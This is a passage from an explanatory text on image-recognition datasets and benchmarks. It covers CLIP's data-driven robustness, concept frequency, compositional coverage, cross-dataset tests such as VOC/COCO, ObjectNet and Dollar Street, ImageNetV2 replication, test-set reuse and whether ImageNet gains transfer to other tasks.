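where x is the best ratio of categories to pictures per category, measured in small trials. If 100 categories with 100 pictures each worked best for 10,000 pictures, x would be 1, and a million pictures would call for 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each. Four times as many pictures would always mean twice as many categories, with twice as many pictures in each.

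### Where the pictures come from

CLIP usually loses less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet when the pictures change, for instance from photographs to drawings. It differs from those networks in several ways, including its use of text, the size of its training set and the source of its pictures. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these differences accounts for the smaller loss.

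To measure robustness separately from general accuracy, they compared each model with ImageNet-trained networks that do equally well on ImageNet. If networks with 70% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 58% on a changed test set, a model that gets 70% on ImageNet and 64% on the changed set is 6 points more robust.

To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with their category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

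They then trained a model on 15 million Flickr pictures from YFCC100M without any text. They used the text only afterwards, to find pictures whose title or description named an ImageNet category, and fine-tuned the model on those. The model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with their text reached 37.9%, and the two were similarly robust. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change robustness by this measure.

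These results are good evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images. Text helped indirectly, because it allowed OpenAI to use images that nobody had sorted into categories. Fang and colleagues credit the images' greater diversity, but they compared whole collections, which also differ in many other ways.

Adding more sources doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock agency Shutterstock. Shutterstock's pictures gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit's gave the models that were most robust to objects in unusual positions and settings.

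The robustness of a model trained on 7.5 million pictures from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION fell between that of models trained on 15 million from either source alone. A model trained on all 30 million pictures also fell between the two. The best single source may therefore be preferable to a mixture if the model will be used on only one kind of picture, though a mixture can still be a reasonable compromise if it will be used on several.

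### How often a concept appears

Even a huge web collection may contain few pictures of a particular thing. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five collections of image-text pairs. They counted a pair only if the text mentioned the concept and a tagging program found it in the picture. They compared the counts with how well models trained on those collections handled each concept.

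Each tenfold increase in a concept's count went with about the same rise in performance. CLIP's ability to classify images without labelled training pictures therefore probably depends heavily on its web data containing the same objects.

The main result is a correlation, so rare concepts may be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. The rare worm snake, for example, may be hard to recognise because it resembles other snakes, however many pictures of it there are. Udandarao and colleagues ran two tests to rule out other explanations. In one, they removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. In the other, they examined models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a different mix of concepts. The correlation held in both.

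The first test makes it unlikely that frequent concepts do well only because the collection contains near copies of the test pictures. But neither test changed the number of examples of one concept while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would train one model with 100 pictures of worm snakes and another with 10,000. Learning curves show that more examples usually help, so frequency probably causes part of the difference. But the slope across concepts may not predict the gain from adding pictures of a single concept.

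Udandarao and colleagues also collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 concepts that were rare in all the collections. Forty CLIP models did worse on these than on ImageNet, some by as much as 20 points, though the gap was smaller for more capable models.

Concepts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in the others. The correlation between concept counts in any two collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. A dataset builder who lacks pictures of worm snakes is therefore unlikely to get many by adding another general crawl, and will have to search for them specifically or photograph them.

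### New combinations of familiar things

No dataset can contain every object in every colour, setting and style, so models have to handle some combinations that are missing from their training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this ability with simple pictures, such as coloured digits and computer-generated shapes. They trained networks to name two properties of each picture, such as digit and colour, but left some combinations out of the training set.

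Two properties with three values each give nine combinations. Networks trained on six of them were almost always right on those six, but their accuracy at naming the digit was about 78 points lower on the other three. For some other properties, accuracy fell much less, by as little as 3 points.

Uselis and colleagues also quadrupled the number of pictures without adding combinations, but accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower. That test was especially hard because each value appeared in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can't learn from any number of such pictures whether "3" refers to the shape or the colour.

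Adding combinations worked much better. With 25 to 75% of the combinations in the training set, networks were right on 60 to 80% of the new ones, and with more than 75% they passed 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the new combinations to choose the best version of each network.

In theory, far fewer combinations could be enough. Suppose a network describes each picture with a list of numbers that is simply the sum of one list for its colour and another for its shape. Then

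blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

so three combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two combinations for each value are then enough to recognise all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. But networks trained from random starting values organised their numbers in this way only after seeing most of the combinations. CLIP and another pretrained model, DINOv2, did so partly, with over 90% accuracy on new combinations for some properties and much less for others.

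Covering a new style only partly in the training images can make recognition worse. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of photographs, sketches, paintings, clip art, infographics and quick doodles. They kept the size of the training set roughly constant and tested each model on sketches of the same categories.

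| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| As above, plus sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1% |
| As above, but with sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Adding images in four other styles helped a great deal, even though none of them were sketches. Then adding sketches of some categories on the answer list lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to link the sketch style itself to those categories. If cows and horses are the only animals that appear as sketches in training, the model would tend to label a sketch of a camel as a cow or a horse. Accuracy was higher when the added sketches showed categories that weren't possible answers,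 which supports this explanation.

Doodles were too different from the other styles for this kind of transfer. A model trained on doodles of some categories recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those categories, but only 1.7% of doodles of the other categories. When a style differs this much, dataset builders should probably include examples of every category in that style.

### Planning the coverage

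Suppose a model must recognise six kinds of farm animal in eight settings, in four kinds of light and at three distances. That makes 6 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 576 combinations, and 50 pictures of each would come to 28,800.

The builder can start by covering every pair of values, such as "sheep" with "road" and "sheep" with "night". A well-chosen set of 48 of the 576 combinations contains every pair, so 50 pictures of each would total only 2,400. The builder can leave out pairs that won't occur in use. This plan prevents any animal from being tied to a single setting, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise the other 528 combinations.

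Before collecting more pictures, the builder should count how many of each pair already exist. With web data, the builder should check both the picture and its text. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5 to 36% of image-text pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and the text shared no concept.

Next, the builder decides how much weight to give each group. If animals on a road at night make up 1% of the footage but are the most dangerous to miss, the builder can make them 10% of the training pictures. Copying the same few pictures would also give the group that weight, but add no variety.

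The builder should also keep some combinations out of training and test the model on them. If the model scores 90% on familiar combinations and 60% on new ones, the training set needs more combinations. If both scores are low and error is still falling as pictures are added, more pictures of the existing combinations may help.

To look for shortcuts, the builder can cover up the animals and test the model on the backgrounds alone. With six equally common animals, guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so a score of 50% would show a strong link between animals and settings. The builder can also remove the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, does this by pasting objects onto plain black, plain white or random noise. A drop in accuracy on these images is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because they also look unlike anything in the training set.

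A builder considering another source may not need to train a model on the combined data before deciding. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, predicted well how robust a model trained on both would be.

Finally, the builder should score each important group separately, because the average can hide a complete failure on a small one. Each group needs enough test pictures to give a reliable score. With 100 pictures per group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation of each score is about 4 points, so a difference of 3 points between sheep on roads and sheep in barns could easily be due to chance.

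## Testing a trained model on pictures from elsewhere

A test set from the same source as the training pictures can't measure how well a model handles pictures from elsewhere. To measure that, researchers take two datasets that label the same categories, train one model on dataset A and another of the same design on dataset B, and run both models on both test sets. Many studies train only on A, but training on B as well helps to distinguish a model's failure to adapt from a test set that is hard for every model.

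### Swapping VOC and COCO

Lin and colleagues made this swap with the 20 categories that VOC and COCO share. They used a deformable parts model, a detector from before deep networks became standard. It detects an object by matching its overall outline and a few parts that can shift slightly relative to one another.

| Training pictures | AP on VOC | AP on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | 29.6 | 16.9 |
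| COCO | 26.8 | 19.1 |

Each detector beat the other on the test set that matched its training pictures. Both scored lower on COCO than on VOC, the VOC-trained detector by 12.7 points and the COCO-trained detector by 7.7. The COCO-trained detector had trained on such pictures, so COCO must be the harder test, which would explain part of the VOC-trained detector's drop without any failure to adapt.

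The average of the two differences, 10.2 points, is a rough estimate of how much harder COCO is than VOC. The remaining 2.5 points of the VOC-trained detector's loss would then come from the mismatch between its training and test pictures. The COCO-trained detector's difference is 2.5 points smaller than the average because its training pictures matched those in the harder test.

This calculation assumes that a point means the same on both tests, which is doubtful when one test is so much harder. Comparing the two detectors on the same test is safer. The COCO-trained detector reached 91% of the other's score on VOC, and the VOC-trained detector reached 88% of the other's score on COCO.

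Lin and colleagues thought the smaller difference of 7.7 points supported the idea that models trained on COCO generalise better to easier datasets. This is weak support, because each detector scored below the other by about the same margin on pictures from the dataset it was not trained on. The experiment was also preliminary and used 55,000 COCO pictures that the team had not yet divided into final training and test sets.

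The results varied widely between categories. On the VOC test, the COCO-trained detector did better than the VOC-trained one on buses (60.1 against 50.5) and much worse on dogs (9.4 against 20.5). Lin and colleagues suggest that difficult training pictures can act as noise if a model is too simple to represent their variety. A deep network might therefore have gained more from COCO's pictures than this detector did.

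### Cars and people in six datasets

Three years earlier, Torralba and Efros had run a larger version of the test with six datasets. They trained a classifier on each one to pick out pictures of cars, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, so that no dataset had the advantage of size. The table gives the average precision for three of the six.

| Training pictures | VOC | ImageNet | Caltech 101 |
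|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Caltech 101 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 |

Caltech 101 had the most misleading scores, because its classifier was almost perfect on its own pictures but came last on the other two sets. The VOC and ImageNet classifiers did about equally well on VOC's pictures. Over all six datasets, classifiers averaged 53.4 on pictures from their own dataset and 27.5 on pictures from the others. Torralba and Efros say that a drop of this size would take the best method in a VOC competition to near the bottom.

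Their results for people show again why a raw drop in score can mislead. The VOC classifier scored 20.7 on its own test and averaged 27.1 on the other datasets. The average was higher because people were very easy to recognise in Caltech 101 and one other small dataset.

Datasets can also differ in the pictures that don't contain the object. A car detector trained on VOC learns to distinguish cars from the other things in VOC, and may never have seen the things in another dataset that look like cars. Torralba and Efros tested this by keeping each dataset's cars but mixing in background pictures from all six datasets. The VOC detector's score fell from 56.3 to 47.1, while the ImageNet detector's didn't fall, probably because ImageNet's other pictures are so varied. Training data for a boat detector should therefore include rivers and lakes without boats, or the model may learn to detect water.

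Training pictures are worth less when they come from a different source than the test pictures. Torralba and Efros estimated that for a detector tested on VOC, one car from LabelMe was worth 0.26 of a car from VOC. VOC had about 1,250 training examples of cars. Getting the benefit of ten times as many would take 12,500 similar examples, or about 48,000 from LabelMe (12,500 / 0.26).

### Guessing the source of a web picture

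Torralba and Efros's classifier could often identify which of twelve datasets a picture came from. Later web collections are far larger and more varied than most of those datasets, which could make their pictures harder to tell apart.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with YFCC100M, DataComp and Conceptual 12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs. They trained a network on a million pictures from each collection to identify which collection a picture came from. On new pictures, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The figure was 77.8% for AlexNet, the ImageNet winner of 2012, and 72.4% for a tiny network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers.

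The test pictures were new to the networks, so the networks had not just memorised their training pictures. As a further check, Liu and He divided a single collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than guessing on new pictures.

Twenty volunteers found the task difficult and averaged only 45.4% accuracy, even though all had a background in machine learning and could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. They mentioned clues such as DataComp's white backgrounds and product pictures.

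Liu and He also tested whether training on one collection prepares a network for another. Web collections share no categories, so Liu and He trained networks to match altered versions of the same picture, a task that needs no labels. For each of six collections, the network trained on it did best. A network trained on a mixture, with a sixth of the pictures from each, came second or third on every collection and had the best average. The mixture was a reasonable compromise, as it was for the CLIP models that Nguyen's team trained.

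### What the networks were using

The collections must differ for the network to reach 84.7% accuracy, but the differences may not matter for recognising objects. One collection may contain more landscapes, or its pictures may have been processed with different software. Liu and He tried to rule out the second explanation by changing colours, adding noise and blurring the pictures. Accuracy stayed above 75% in all these tests, and they concluded that the network relied on more than traces left by software.

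In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) instead reduced each picture to one kind of information and trained a new network or text model on that alone.

| Information kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects, without names | 73.2% |
| Category of each pixel | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes around objects, with names | 61.9% |
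| Average colour | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content, because captions contain no pixels. A program that read only a one-sentence caption for each picture was right almost twice as often as guessing would be. YFCC100M has more outdoor scenes and darker pictures, while DataComp has many digital graphics. The percentages are not shares of a total, because outlines and captions contain some of the same information.

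Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that much of the accuracy comes from picture size. Networks usually need every picture at the same size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a small picture leaves different traces from shrinking a large one, and the collections contain different mixtures of sizes. Blurring or recolouring the resized pictures doesn't reliably remove these traces.

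In one test, networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from were given 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks attributed 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels wide, a common size in Conceptual 12M, the networks attributed about half to that collection. The textures contained nothing to recognise, so size must have affected the answers.

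Saleknia and Sabokrou then shrank all the real pictures to 112 pixels and enlarged them again, which partly evens out the traces. One network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%, though some of that drop may come from the detail lost in shrinking rather than from the change to the traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also looked for differences in content without training a network on the collections' names. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to sort the pictures into three groups by similarity. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the same method matched the ten categories for 82% of pictures. They conclude that the collections' content differs far less than the earlier accuracy suggested.

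They are probably right that 84.7% overstates the difference in content, but 47% probably understates it. Sorting pictures by similarity finds the largest differences among them, such as those between people and landscapes, and can miss smaller ones that separate the collections. The caption test, at 63.8%, is a better guide to how well the collections can be told apart by content alone.

Traces of image processing can also affect ordinary recognition. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) artificially linked ImageNet's categories to JPEG compression, which shrinks picture files and slightly alters the pixels. They assigned each category one of 22 compression settings, applied it to a chosen share of the category's training pictures and gave the rest random settings.

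When the link was strong, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures did worse on the ordinary validation set but better on validation pictures with the same artificial link. A builder who tested only on pictures from the same source would have seen an improvement, even though the network had learned to recognise compression settings.

The natural link in ImageNet is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Topics are also linked to camera settings in web collections such as LAION, where pictures of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. When Stojnić and colleagues trained models on three equally large selections of LAION's pictures, the selection with the weakest such link produced the best recognition. Randomly blurring pictures, changing their colours and turning some grey during training also made networks much less sensitive to compression and camera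 traces.

### ObjectNet

A second web dataset may share many of the first one's biases, since people choose what to photograph and upload. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *ObjectNet* by paying crowd workers to take new photographs at home. They wanted pictures of objects in positions and places that people seldom photograph, whereas ImageNetV2's builders had tried to repeat ImageNet's procedure.

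A phone app named an object for the worker to photograph, such as a chair, without showing an example. It then chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations at random. A box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, so a worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its back in a bathroom.

The workers took 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000 after checking each by hand. Many workers who didn't have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen, and these pictures made up 23% of the total. At the reported average of a minute and a half per picture and $10 an hour, the photographs cost about $24,000 in wages, or 48 cents for each one kept.

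ObjectNet has 313 categories, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 on the shared categories. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. Newer networks did better on both, but the gap stayed about the same.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the conditions they varied. A ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. But they picked the best and worst conditions separately for each category and then averaged the results, which exaggerates the differences.

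The network averaged 29% accuracy on the shared categories. If it got 29% of a category's pictures right in every room, then with about 40 pictures per room, each room's score would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of four rooms would on average score about 15 points above the worst. The gap between backgrounds could therefore be mostly chance. The experiments in which Xiao's team pasted objects onto new backgrounds are better evidence that backgrounds matter.

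Training on a few ObjectNet pictures helped less than it usually does with a new dataset. ObjectNet's licence forbids such training, but the team made one exception for its own test. With eight pictures per category, accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

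### A smaller gap for isolated objects

ObjectNet's pictures, like many of ImageNet's, often contain several objects but have only one label, so a network can be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture. To address this, Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the categories it shares with ImageNet, then tested networks on only the contents of the boxes.

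Testing models on boxes around the objects, instead of on whole pictures, recovered about 10 to 15 points of the reported loss. When Borji ran the same code on both, the boxes scored 20 to 30 points higher, but that code had scored lower on whole pictures than the original test. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70%, so for some categories the surroundings caused most of the errors.

A large gap remained. Borji (2020) estimated in *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, that even a gain of 30 points over the original results would leave networks at least 15 points below their ImageNet scores. The comparison slightly favours ObjectNet, because networks were given a box showing where each ObjectNet object was, while the ImageNet scores came from whole pictures.

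Borji also found wrong labels and objects that people could hardly recognise, such as a printer in dim light. These problems limit how well any model can do. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, people were correct about 95% of the time, but they had to say which objects were in the scene, which is easier than guessing the one that somebody had labelled.

ObjectNet shows that an ImageNet score is a poor predictor of how well a network will recognise household objects in unusual positions. It doesn't measure how much accuracy would drop in an ordinary kitchen, where chairs mostly stand upright.

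### Countries and incomes

Ordinary kitchens also differ from home to home. Dollar Street, a worldwide collection of pictures of everyday objects, labels each picture with the household's location and income, so researchers can score a model separately on pictures from richer and poorer homes.

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) describes such a test of six recognition systems. Accuracy rose with household income, but the effect of income is hard to separate from the effect of country. Web collections contain few pictures from poor countries, and that alone could make accuracy rise with income, even if a family's own income made no difference.

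The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 2,221 pictures from India, the country with the most pictures. Accuracy was still correlated with income, which suggests that both location and income matter. The correlation doesn't show what causes the errors on pictures from poorer homes. The objects may look different, the rooms may be darker, or the photographs may be taken from further away.

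For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same category. They noted how it differed, for example in the object's pose, size or style, or in whether something hid part of the object. Researchers can then check which differences are more common in poorer homes and which are associated with recognition errors. A dataset builder would need more cluttered pictures if hidden objects explained most of the performance gap, or pictures of different objects if style did.

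Part of the gap may come from the labels. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* notes that Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use rather than by what it is. If a family keeps its clothes in a cardboard box and the label is "wardrobe", a model that outputs "box" is marked wrong. Such cases are probably more common in poorer homes, where people more often have to use one object in place of another.

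A model's average score can rise while the gap in accuracy between rich and poor households widens. If accuracy goes from 70 to 80% for rich households and from 50 to 55% for poor ones, the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points.

A model that improves on ImageNet doesn't always improve as much on other datasets. In the WebLI-100B study, using 100 times as many training pairs cut the error in naming objects by 16% on ImageNet and 20% on GeoDE, the other worldwide collection, but by only 5% on Dollar Street. Some of the remaining errors on Dollar Street may come from labels based on how an object is used, since more training pictures would not correct such errors.

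### Why theory seldom predicts the loss

It would save work to calculate a model's error on new pictures without labelling any. A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues gives an upper limit on that error for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a dog:

error on new pictures ≤ error on old pictures + D + λ

D measures how much the two sets of pictures differ for models of a given kind. Any two such models disagree on a certain fraction of the old pictures and a certain fraction of the new ones. D is the largest possible difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. The other term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of the error rates on old and new pictures that a single model of that kind could achieve.

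Suppose a dog classifier is wrong on 5% of the old pictures, and a network for telling old pictures from new ones marks 90% of the new pictures as new, along with 10% of the old ones by mistake. If the family of models is flexible enough, it includes two that disagree on exactly the pictures the network marks as new. Their rates of disagreement on new and old pictures differ by 80 percentage points, so D is at least that large. The theorem's upper limit on the classifier's error on the new pictures is then at least 85%, which is useless because tossing a coin would be wrong only 50% of the time.

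D is so large because it reflects the worst pair of models, not the classifier the builder wants to use. The network might tell the pictures apart by traces of resizing that have no effect on whether the classifier recognises a dog. Networks can usually tell which dataset a picture came from, even with large web collections, so the limit is probably this loose for most pairs of real datasets.

λ is also unknown without labels for the new pictures, and a builder who has those labels can measure the model's error on them directly. λ still helps explain failures. If one dataset counts a desk with a plate on it as a dining table and the other doesn't, no model can be right on both, however similar the pictures look.

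It is easier to label a sample of pictures from the place where the model will be used. If the model's true error rate there is 20%, a random sample of 400 pictures will usually give an estimate within 4 percentage points of it.

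## Judging whether a higher score is progress

Suppose a new network gets 80% of ImageNet's validation pictures right and the previous best got 75%. This gain leaves open three possibilities, each of which needs a different test. Researchers have tuned models on those 50,000 pictures for years, so the new network may only be better adapted to them. It may be better on ImageNet but no better at reading X-rays. Even if it is better at everything, someone might have invented it just as soon without a shared benchmark.

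### Whether years of reuse spoiled the test set

To check whether models have overfitted a test set, researchers can collect a new one in the same way and run the same models on it. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same period as ImageNet's and showed them to crowd workers with instructions modelled on the originals. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who accepted it is called its selection frequency.

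The workers also judged some of the old validation pictures, so the team could match the two sets. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. The result was ImageNetV2, with 10,000 pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on the old pictures | Accuracy on the new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
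| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new pictures, far more than chance could explain with that many pictures. But PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old pictures to 28.2 on the new ones. If the later models had owed their scores to tuning on the old pictures, their lead over earlier models would have shrunk. The models' ranking hardly changed, with ResNet-152 in 21st place on both sets.

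Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could still have raised every model's old score by about the same amount, which their comparison wouldn't reveal. They also copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, so a model that had learned ImageNet's labelling habits would do well on both test sets. Beyer and colleagues corrected the labels and found that, among the better models, accuracy on the original labels was less closely linked to accuracy on the new ones.

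### How the choice of pictures lowered the scores

Recht's team suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, so they made two more test sets from the same candidates.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Choose from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

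The team checked all three sets for wrong labels. Even so, average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about the same as the range in accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

The matched set was harder than the old validation set, even though it was matched to that set's average selection frequency of 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many workers would accept a picture, and the error affects the two sets differently.

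Suppose a category has 1,000 candidate pictures from Flickr, of which 900 are unclear and 100 are clear. Half of all workers would accept any given unclear picture, and 90% would accept any given clear one. The old validation set has the reverse mixture, 90% clear and 10% unclear, because people have already filtered it. Among pictures that get exactly eight yes votes out of ten, about two-thirds of the Flickr candidates are unclear, compared with about 2% of the old pictures. So when an old picture is matched to a new one with the same eight votes, the old one is usually clear and the new one unclear.

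Engstrom's team had 40 workers judge each picture, and the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this difference reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. Each point gained on the old pictures then corresponded to about one point on the new ones, so there was still no sign that later models had overfitted more. The team couldn't determine with this method whether the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting or from other differences between the sets.

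Selection also affected ImageNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt built a version of ImageNet by choosing web pictures from their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on this version than on the original. They attribute this to people favouring stereotypical examples when they look at a picture before accepting it.

### Why reuse did less harm than theory allows

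When researchers choose k models in advance and test them on n pictures, the largest error in the scores is roughly √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to design later models, the largest error can be as large as √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 50,000 pictures, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 1.2 and 14 percentage points respectively.

An entrant could cause an error of the second kind without looking at any pictures. On a yes-or-no task, the entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

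*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that resists this. It shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the best score is 80.0% and the margin is half a point, the leaderboard still shows 80.0% after a submission that scores 80.3%, so the entrant learns little from small random differences. Researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to, since they mostly build on the best published model and ignore ideas that didn't beat it.

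Similarity between models also limits overfitting to the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. A test set that happens to suit one model therefore tends to suit the others too, so choosing the model with the highest score inflates that score less.

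Mania and colleagues calculated that, even without relying on this similarity, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's validation set and have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the similarity into account roughly quadruples that number. The calculation assumes that nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models. Competitions still need to limit submissions because a team could use scores from the test server in this way.

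### Whether better ImageNet models are better at other tasks

The test here is to train an older and a newer model for another task, with equal tuning effort, and compare them. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le did this with 16 networks and 12 datasets, including VOC and images of food, flowers, pets and textures. When they fine-tuned the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average performance on the other tasks was 0.96. When they froze the networks and trained only a simple classifier on top, it was 0.99.

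The correlation was only 0.55 when the networks started from random values. It was 0.86 for datasets with at least 10,000 pictures and 0.29 for smaller ones, where it could have been due to chance. ImageNet pretraining hardly helped on cars and aircraft. One network reached 92.7% on cars without it and 93.3% with it.

The 0.99 correlation also depends on training every network the same way. Four common training choices, including dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But they lowered frozen networks' performance on other tasks by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Kornblith and colleagues found no significant correlation among ready-made networks, whose training differed. Someone who chooses a frozen network by a one-point lead on ImageNet could easily choose the one that does worse on another task.

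All 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 models on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers the models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet and puts every task's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
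|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope pictures | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Correlations tend to be low when models are about equally good, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kornblith's 16 networks covered an even narrower range of ImageNet accuracy, from 71.6% to 80.8%.

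A flat result can also mean that a task is so easy that older models have already reached the limit. Fang and colleagues ruled this out for eye damage by looking at a Kaggle competition, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement with doctors' gradings. The winning team reached 0.936 by combining several models and using extra data. With larger pictures, more training data and more random changes to the pictures during training, the researchers' ResNet-50 reached 0.896, so there was still room to improve, but the deeper ResNet-152 reached only 0.890 despite its higher ImageNet score.

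Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* to test whether a very different dataset would have ranked the well-known networks in the same order. They chose 1,000 WordNet categories outside ImageNet's list and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B. A language model selected the pictures by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels.

They then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent ones, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But on both datasets the best network was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet, and the networks' relative improvements over AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

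This is strong evidence that a dataset with noisy labels can still be used to rank model designs correctly. ImageNot, with its noisy labels, was less useful for pretraining, since networks pretrained on it did worse on CIFAR-10 than those pretrained on ImageNet.

Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that a field working on ImageNot could have made the same improvements. That goes further than their experiment shows, because all nine designs they tested were already famous, mostly for doing well on ImageNet. A design that suited ImageNot but failed on ImageNet would probably never have become well known enough to be included.

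Like ImageNet, ImageNot consists of a million web photographs, while the six practical datasets have between about 3,000 and 46,000 training pictures each, from microscopes, satellites and other special sources. ImageNet's ranking of models therefore seems to predict their ranking well on large collections of web photographs but poorly on specialised pictures, so a hospital should compare models on its own scans.

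### Whether shared benchmarks sped up research

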